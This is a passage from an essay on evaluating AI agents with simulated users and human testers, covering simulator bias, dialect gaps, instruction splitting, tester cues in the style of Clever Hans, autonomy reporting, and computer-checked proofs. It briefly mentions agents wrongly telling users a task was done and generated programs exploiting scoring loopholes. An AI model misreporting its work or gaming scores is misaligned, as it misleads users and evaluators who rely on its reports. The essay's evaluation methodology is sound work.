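Simulators can also inflate ratings. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the participants, about the same conversations. One question asked whether the agent felt human-like, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes". GPT-5.1's answers averaged 1.11 points higher than the participants' on a scale with a range of 2, a difference of 55 percent of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, and its overall score was higher by 18 percent of the scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so the inflation was limited to the quality of the experience.

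Participants' judgments don't establish which tasks succeeded. They rated as successful 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the database check. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness in the check, and other researchers have found faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring. But participants couldn't see the database, and some may have believed an agent that wrongly told them the task was done.

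Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not easily fix it. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11 percent. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

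### Differences between groups of speakers

A simulator may stand in for some users better than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers had first run every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 percent. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer on the chosen tasks was therefore 50 percent.

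With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The overall difference from the simulator was small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, which the agent never solved with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate was 60 percent with the simulator but 39.0 percent with people.

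The study's design partly explains the understatement on hard tasks. The simulated success rate on these tasks was zero, so any success with people meant that the simulation had understated the agent's success rate. Five runs are also too few to show that the agent can't solve a task, since an agent that solves it one time in five has a 33 percent chance of failing all five. The overstatement on moderate tasks is harder to attribute to chance. The agent solved about 68 percent of all retail tasks with this simulator, so repeating tasks picked for a 60 percent success rate should have produced a slightly higher rate, not one 21 points lower. Still, each difficulty level contained only three tasks.

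The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is in percentage points, so 13.0 corresponds to 0.130 on the scale used above.

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

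The simulator matched speakers of African American English and Indian English least well. Differences in the agent's success rate between countries were small enough to be chance. Among Americans of all ages, however, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with speakers of African American English, a difference too large to be chance. The gap was 19 percentage points among people over 55, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American English.

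So a simulated score of 50 percent would be almost exactly right on average for one American group and 11 points too high for the other. A company that tested only with the simulator would unintentionally assume that its customers talk like the first group.

The study can't show which features of speech caused the gap. Participants reported their own dialect, and the researchers kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The two groups wrote messages of similar length and politeness, but the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0 percent of conversations with speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2 percent for speakers of Standard American English.

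Limiting the simulator to one or two polite phrases per conversation reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Some of these changes may be noise, because 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when the researchers reran them. Giving the simulator a typical name and city for each country improved the fit for India but worsened it for Kenya.

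Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people. With the simulator, the agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of failures and the simulated user alone in 40 percent. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 24 percent and the user alone in 62 percent. Users' mistakes therefore account for much of a lower score with people, so that score is not simply a truer measure of the agent.

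### Changing the simulator

The choice of simulator can change a score as much as the choice of agent. As the agent, GPT-4o solved 67.0 percent of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In a later test with other agents, *GAUGE* (2026) replaced a Claude Sonnet customer with GPT-5.4 and kept the tasks, agents and scoring the same. The average task score fell from 0.32 to 0.21. With both customers, simulated satisfaction did not track whether the task succeeded.

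Simulators also break their rules. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that 48 to 61 percent of successes with ordinary simulators came from conversations containing a violation, such as revealing key information early or giving in when the agent struggled. A more tightly controlled simulator lowered the share to 34 percent. The agent might have succeeded without the violations, so these figures don't show that half the successes were false. Discarding every conversation with a violation would bias the score toward short, easy conversations, which offer fewer chances to break a rule. It is safer to rerun those tasks until the simulator follows its rules, and to report how many reruns that took.

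There is also no single best simulator to standardise on. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared simulators with real outcomes on a newer version of tau-bench, where agents working with people succeeded 61 percent of the time. Different measures of realism ranked the simulators differently, and some that sounded human were poor at reproducing the reasons conversations failed.

### Deliberately difficult users

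An evaluator whose simulated users are too helpful can make them less so. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off topic, lose their temper, or send messages that are too short or cut off halfway. A separate module tracks which facts the user has passed on, and the researchers reran any conversation in which the agent had not received them all. A drop in success therefore comes from the user's behavior, not from missing information.

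The table shows success rates for three of the five models on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ.

| Simulated user | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7 | 77.8 | 62.6 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 89.3 | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| Goes off topic | 89.3 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| Loses patience | 90.7 | 69.4 | 47.5 |
| Sends incomplete messages | 88.2 | 69.9 | 48.6 |

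Testing with the cooperative user hid much of the difference between models. GPT-4.1-mini led Qwen3-235B by 15 points with that user and by 32 with the one who went off topic. Even GPT-4.1-mini fell to 76.1 percent when the user both went off topic and sent incomplete messages. When the simulator was simply prompted to behave this way, the score fell only to 87.6 percent, which is consistent with the disappointing result of the human-like prompt for GPT-5-mini.

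Difficult users don't always lower a model's performance. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model on these tasks, did slightly better with impatient users than with cooperative ones. Some failures depended on the test's limit of 30 steps, because models spent steps apologising to angry users or dealing with complaints. Nine judges found these simulated users more realistic than users simulated by prompting alone about 70 percent of the time, but nobody compared them with real customers. The results show which behaviours a model handles badly but don't measure how often it will encounter them.

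### Instructions in pieces

Laban and colleagues varied when the user gives information by splitting complete instructions from standard benchmarks into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours, and must then change its answer to five.

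The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the facts arrived one at a time than when the instruction came complete. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given all the reworded facts as a list in one message kept 95 percent of their performance. The researchers also tried other ways of presenting the facts to two of the models on four of the tasks.

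| What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |

The user supplies the same facts in every row. Rewording accounts for about 2 of the 34 points between GPT-4o's best and worst scores, and the other 32 come from when and how often the user gives the facts. With a simulator that gives all the facts at once, the model scores near the top of this table. Real users probably fall between the top and bottom rows, and where they fall may vary with the task.

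Whether an instruction was split mattered more than how many pieces it was split into. When the researchers split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces, two were enough to cause the loss. Results also became erratic. The best and worst runs for the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average, so a single run at each setting would be weak evidence of performance.

Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the loss in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplies every fact and never changes its mind. In the 2026 conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues add that a model gets credit for its best answer at any point, which also favours conversations with several messages. But when a conversation goes wrong, the simulated user can't put the whole request into one new message or start again, as a person can. The repair counts show that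 people often reword requests.

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had found an average loss of 33 percent in the latest models, though only 10 to 20 percent for some models on Python tasks. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found losses of 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 for GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but lost more than Luna. These losses are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues scored only the final reply. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found an average loss with every document search method tested, partly because a question asked in pieces turns up different documents.

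A model's own early replies cause some of the loss. Li and colleagues replaced them with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened in a rerun even with the early replies left in place. The average gain across all tasks was only 2.7 points, so telling a model to ignore its earlier answers will sometimes help and sometimes hurt.

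### Help as a variable

Since no single simulated user represents everyone, an evaluator should test several deliberately chosen levels of help and publish the results for each. RECODE-H, a benchmark with five levels of feedback, is a precedent. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), richer feedback significantly improved GPT-5's results on it.

The levels should differ in only one kind of help. To study the timing of information, an evaluator can reuse Laban and colleagues' five conditions. To study corrections, the simulated users should all give the same facts in the opening message and differ only in how they respond to a wrong answer. The evaluator should use an answer key, rather than the simulator, to determine whether an answer is wrong. The program should also give the simulator only the information it may reveal in the next message, so that it can't leak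 other hints.

Suppose a travel company compares two models on 200 booking tasks. At level 0, the simulated user accepts any answer and leaves. At level 1, it tells the model once if an answer is wrong. At level 2, it also names the condition the model missed. The company runs each task ten times at each level and gets these invented results.

| Level of help | Model A (% solved) | Model B (% solved) |
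|---|---|---|
| 0: accepts any answer | 70 | 55 |
| 1: says the answer is wrong | 76 | 70 |
| 2: says what is wrong | 82 | 86 |

A leads by 15 points at level 0, which measures unaided ability. B makes better use of help and leads by 4 points at level 2. A company that tested only with a simulator that gives a lot of help would have picked B.

Which model is better for customers depends on how they respond to errors. Suppose the company's logs show that 50 percent of customers let a wrong answer pass, 30 percent object without explaining, and 20 percent explain. The expected success rates are

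Model A: 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 76 + 0.2 × 82 = 74.2 percent

Model B: 0.5 × 55 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 86 = 65.7 percent

This calculation assumes that customers are equally likely to speak up on every task. If they notice errors mainly on tasks where the model would easily recover, both forecasts will be wrong.

The company therefore needs to check a sample against real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. A hundred conversations per model would give each success rate a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That is enough to detect inflation of 14 points, the largest in their study, but confirming that A beats B by 8 points would take roughly 500 conversations per model. The sample should include the groups of speakers who will use the system, with separate results for each group. If the company adjusts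 its simulator to match these people, it needs to test the adjusted version against conversations with different people.

Suppose people solve 72 percent of the tasks with A, close to the forecast, but only 52 percent with B. The transcripts show customers objecting to correct answers and B abandoning them. None of the three levels could have revealed this, because the simulated user objected only when the model's answer was wrong according to the answer key. The company should add a level below zero, at which the user disputes correct answers, and test both models again.

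## Limiting and recording the tester's help

An evaluator can program a simulated user to reveal only certain facts. But a human tester who knows the right answer may give some of it away without meaning to, and may honestly deny having done so.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for the sum of two numbers, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans even answered strangers when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

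The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans was usually right when his questioner knew the answer, but in these tests he was nearly always wrong. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten. Pfungst kept making this movement even after he discovered it, so warning questioners to be careful would not have solved the problem.

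A typed chat hides the tester's posture, but the tester still decides when to object, which step to ask about and when to stop.

### Kambhampati's argument

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) applies the lesson of Clever Hans to language models. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had tested GPT models on planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of the block problems. It did far worse when the group disguised the names of the objects and actions, although ordinary planning software had no trouble with them. Other researchers reported better results after prompting a model repeatedly. Kambhampati objected that the model may only be guessing in such sessions, while a person who can tell right answers from wrong ones steers it, deliberately or not.

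Collins had argued that people repair a machine's output and then credit the machine. Kambhampati's point is about the tester's knowledge, which can raise a model's score even when the model knows nothing. Suppose a model guesses on a set of four-option questions and gets 25 percent right. A tester who knows the answers writes "Are you sure?" after each wrong answer, and the model switches to an option it hasn't tried. Its score rises to 50 percent after one round, 75 after two and 100 after three.

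Suppose a tester who doesn't know the answers sends "Are you sure?" once after every answer, and the model always switches. The score stays at 25 percent, because switching makes every right answer wrong and corrects only a third of the wrong ones. The informed tester sends the same words but reveals which answers are wrong by choosing when to send them.

Kambhampati recommends asking whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the follow-ups add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again. He proposes using an automatic checker. In planning, this is a program that checks the proposed plan, sends any errors back to the model and certifies the final version.

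A checker gives no unconscious cues, but it still helps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with five possible actions at each, and only one of the roughly 95 trillion possible plans works. A checker that reports only "wrong" would be almost useless to a model that guesses, but one that identifies the first wrong step would lead that model to the right plan after at most 80 corrections, four for each step. The result therefore measures the model and the checker together, which is appropriate for a product that will include the checker but not for measuring the model's unaided ability.

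### Where the argument applies

The argument applies to sessions where someone who knows the answer, or can recognise it, reacts to what the model writes. It doesn't apply to a single answer to a fixed prompt, or to a long run where nobody intervenes. An earlier version in Communications of the ACM obscured this distinction by equating human steering with "chain of thought" prompting. That term usually means asking a model to write out its reasoning, which doesn't require anyone to react. The 2024 version omits the term.

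Even in a guided session, the argument shows only that the tester could have steered the model. An evaluator can measure the effect of steering by randomly assigning tasks to testers who know the answers and testers who don't. If the model solves 80 percent of tasks with informed testers and 72 percent with uninformed ones, the 8-point difference comes from what the informed testers knew. Detecting a difference that size takes roughly 440 sessions with each kind of tester.

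Kambhampati goes too far in writing that the credit or blame "falls squarely on the human in the loop". A tester who writes only "wrong" to a model working on the 20-step plan gives it almost no information about the correct plan, so if the model then finds the plan, it deserves most of the credit.

His wider conclusion, that language models do not reason or plan, was based on models up to GPT-4, and newer models have since proved open conjectures. He also doubted that models could improve their own answers by criticising them, because his group had found that this made results worse. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report the opposite for Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one part writes a proof, another looks for errors and a third revises it. All three parts run on Gemini. Aletheia scored higher on olympiad-level problems than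 Gemini Deep Think did on the same model, even when Deep Think used more computation. No person took part in the exchanges between the parts, so a tester's cues can't explain the improvement.

### Rules for testers

Testers should not know the answers. However, uninformed testers can't recognise a confident error and may talk the model out of a correct answer, and the evaluator needs someone else to do the scoring. In specialised fields, anyone who can follow the conversation may be able to work out the answer, so testers can write down their own answer before the session. The evaluator can then report results separately for those who had it right.

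A fixed list of permitted replies, such as "Please continue" and "Please check your answer against the request", limits what testers can add. Testers also need rules for when to send each reply, such as asking for a check after every first answer.

Such a list makes the conversation stilted, and a model that asks a sensible question may get a useless reply. Feng and colleagues give an idea of how much a ban on clarification can hurt a model's results. They ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Experts could definitively mark 200 of its proposed solutions right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. A sentence of clarification might have ruled out many of these readings, although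 the intended problems could still have been too hard for Aletheia.

To reduce this drawback, the evaluator can write a sheet of facts for each task and let testers answer the model's questions from it. For questions the sheet doesn't cover, the standard reply can tell the model to make a reasonable assumption and state it. If a request turns out to be ambiguous, the evaluator should correct it, rerun every model on the new version and publish both sets of scores.

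No sheet can cover open-ended research, where people often discover what they want along the way. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program and scores each version with a test the user supplies. The mathematicians kept revising their goals and tests in response to results. An evaluation that barred such changes would have measured something quite different from how they worked.

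Retries can raise scores even without hints, so capping them keeps patient testers from producing better scores than busy ones. But a cap can also stop a conversation before the AI recovers from a mistake, and recovery matters in long tasks. The evaluator can therefore set a generous cap and use the saved answers to calculate the success rate after each retry.

Publishing only the best of several sessions inflates scores in the same way. A model with a 10 percent chance of success in each independent session has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20. The score should include every session, even those the tester abandoned. An average may hide a single success that matters, such as a new proof or evidence of a dangerous capability. The evaluator can report that success separately, with the number of sessions it took.

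Testers should also log every intervention, including any made before the first prompt. Bäuerle and colleagues describe how specialists approached the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it for a time-limited search program than when they asked directly for the arrangement of spheres. The run could then continue unattended for days, but it had started with expert help. People also had to close loopholes that let programs raise their scores without solving the problem.

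Testers can also help early by asking an easier warm-up problem first. OpenAI warns that GPT-5 can be sensitive to such problems when it assists scientists, and describes the successes it has published as curated illustrations. A useful log therefore includes draft prompts, warm-up problems, changes to the scoring, every message and every edit to the output. Keeping this log takes time and may expose private material, and testers may help less than usual if they know someone will read it.

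### The FirstProof run

FirstProof, a mathematics test, followed several of these rules. It consists of ten research problems that a group of mathematicians had solved but not published, though a sketch of one solution was online. The group released the problems on 5 February 2026 and its solutions after a deadline on 13 February. Until then, outsiders had almost no known answers they could use to guide an AI.

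Feng and colleagues copied the problem statements into Aletheia word for word. A prompt they had written beforehand filtered the answers and produced the final documents, so nobody had to edit them. They did this twice, with different versions of Gemini. By majority expert opinion, one run solved four problems and the other solved five. Together the runs solved six, which Feng and colleagues present as the main result. Experts disagreed about one solution, which five of seven judged correct. The separate totals of four and five are a better guide than the combined six to what a single run would solve.

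OpenAI also entered, using an internal model. Feng and colleagues believe that experts accept five of its solutions. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the work but didn't disclose how, so comparing its five solutions with Aletheia's six doesn't show which model works better alone.

Problems like these are hard to reuse. Once the solutions are online, a model with internet access may simply look them up.

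### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng and colleagues propose two ways to report help. One is a three-level scale of autonomy, which they apply to their own results.

| Level | Source of the core mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H (primarily human) | People, with minor AI contributions | A paper on decision processes, in which Aletheia improved a bound |
| C (collaboration) | People and AI, both essential | A paper on independent sets, in which Aletheia outlined a proof and the authors completed it |
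| A (essentially autonomous) | AI, with no essential human intervention | A paper calculating constants called eigenweights |

A separate 0-to-4 scale rates the importance of the result, so that an autonomous solution to an easy problem isn't mistaken for a major advance.

Assigning a level takes judgment. Feng and colleagues put the improved bound at Level H partly because the human authors could have supplied it themselves, yet Aletheia's bound was better than any the mathematicians had found. The levels also don't show how often a system succeeds. The eigenweights paper came from tests on many research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them.

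They also propose a human-AI interaction card, a short table of who did what, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper lists three human requests, each for a different family of cases, and three correct solutions from Aletheia. The card for the independent sets paper shows that the authors worked out the details of Aletheia's outline and found simpler proofs.

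These cards describe how a successful result was reached. For an evaluation, they also need to record failures and what the tester knew. The sample below is for an invented test in which the model has to draw up a chess timetable for seven players over seven rounds. Each pair meets once, each player has one round off, and Ana has round 3 off.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester's knowledge | Had not seen a valid timetable |
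| Help before the session | Evaluator reworded the request once, after a trial with another model |
| Permitted help | Facts from the sheet if the model asks; one standard request to check |
| 1. Tester | Pastes the request unchanged |
| 2. Model | Asks whether players need equal numbers of games with white and black |
| 3. Tester | Replies from the sheet that colours don't matter |
| 4. Model | Gives a timetable in which two players meet twice |
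| 5. Tester | Sends the standard request to check |
| 6. Model | Gives a new timetable |
| Scoring | A program accepts the new timetable, after the session has ended |
| Edits and departures from the rules | None |
| All sessions on this task | 10 started and 10 counted; 5 valid at first, 7 after the check |
| Autonomy level | A |

Strictly, this session measures joint performance, because the tester answered a question. But the card shows that the answer contained no part of the timetable. If the tester had pointed out which players met twice, that would have to be recorded on the card as help with the task.

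### Contributions part by part

Assigning one level to a whole project can hide a decisive contribution. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, an October 2026 proposal for information theory, Tian and Narayanan recommend separately describing the main parts of a result, such as a lemma, a construction or a calculation. A short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle.

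They also divide research into four stages, each with its own scale: formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. The scale for solving distinguishes a direct prompt, a sustained exchange with people and an automated search. Verification is separate from origin, so a lemma that an AI system wrote remains an AI contribution after people have checked it. Tian and Narayanan advise against percentages of credit, because measuring credit by time spent, length of text or importance would give different numbers.

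The same approach works for an ordinary chat. In the jacket example, the shopper set the problem and found the method, and the model did the division. This description is more informative about the model than "solved with help" would be.

The scheme depends on what people disclose. Tian and Narayanan applied it to recent results and often had to leave the solving stage unclassified, because the published accounts didn't explain how people had worked with the model.

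### Unaided completion at OpenAI

Some developers now measure how often agents finish real work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers research tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. It also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

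These rates exclude help during the task, but they still depend on which tasks researchers choose. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated. For example, agents might complete 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks then rose from 26 to 72 percent, the overall rate would double from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. Researchers may instead have begun to delegate harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement. Giving old and new agents the same sample of tasks would show how much the agents themselves improved.

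Counting tasks completed with help as successes would produce much higher figures. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Including those tasks therefore more than doubled the number of successes. OpenAI has since changed its method, so this ratio doesn't apply to the November figures.

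The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's measure with Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

Testers also need a rule for counting uncertain outcomes. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts left them out. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent.

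*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that OpenAI's agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. Its benchmark-based estimate of the task length that agents complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal estimate. The ratio is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark figure from a general index of model capability. In January, Anthropic found the opposite pattern, with Claude handling much longer tasks in real chats than on a benchmark. Help may explain part of the difference, since Claude's users could steer the model and OpenAI counted only tasks without intervention. But the models, tasks and grading also differed.

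### A computer-checked proof

A recent proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture shows what user help can explain when a computer has checked the result. Suppose someone sends a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, through a channel that flips each bit with probability p. The sender may summarise the original string, X, in a single bit, f(X). The conjecture limits how much information the received string, Y, can give about that bit:

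I(f(X); Y) ≤ 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the channel flips a tenth of the bits, the limit is about 0.53 bits. The sender can reach it by using one bit of the original string as the summary, and the conjecture is that no other summary does better.

Tian and Narayanan describe several proofs of the conjecture, including one by Mahdavifar and Beirami. Mahdavifar and Beirami say that AI systems produced the proof and its detailed derivations under their high-level direction and feedback. Their revised paper, available by late October 2026, links to a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The paper also extends the problem to summaries of several bits. The authors contributed more to that work, choosing the constructions and interpreting the evidence, so their help with each part needs to be described separately.

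The Lean checker accepts only valid steps, whoever suggested them, so the user's help can't explain why the proof passes. Informal proofs don't get this check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error. Even with Lean, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. For a related inequality, Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos wrote the formal statements themselves and had OpenAI's Codex generate the proofs.

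Help from Mahdavifar and Beirami may explain how the AI systems found the proof. Unlike the questioner who gave Hans the sum, they had no finished proof to give away. But experts can recognise a promising idea or a dead end without knowing the whole answer, and their feedback may have saved the systems from many failed attempts. The account doesn't show whether the same systems would have succeeded without it.

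OpenAI has also published a Lean-checked proof of the conjecture and says an internal model produced it. This suggests that less guidance may be enough, but Tian and Narayanan could not tell from the published material how people had worked with the model. Rerunning the systems on the bare statement would no longer show whether they need guidance, unless they had not trained on the published proofs and could not access them.
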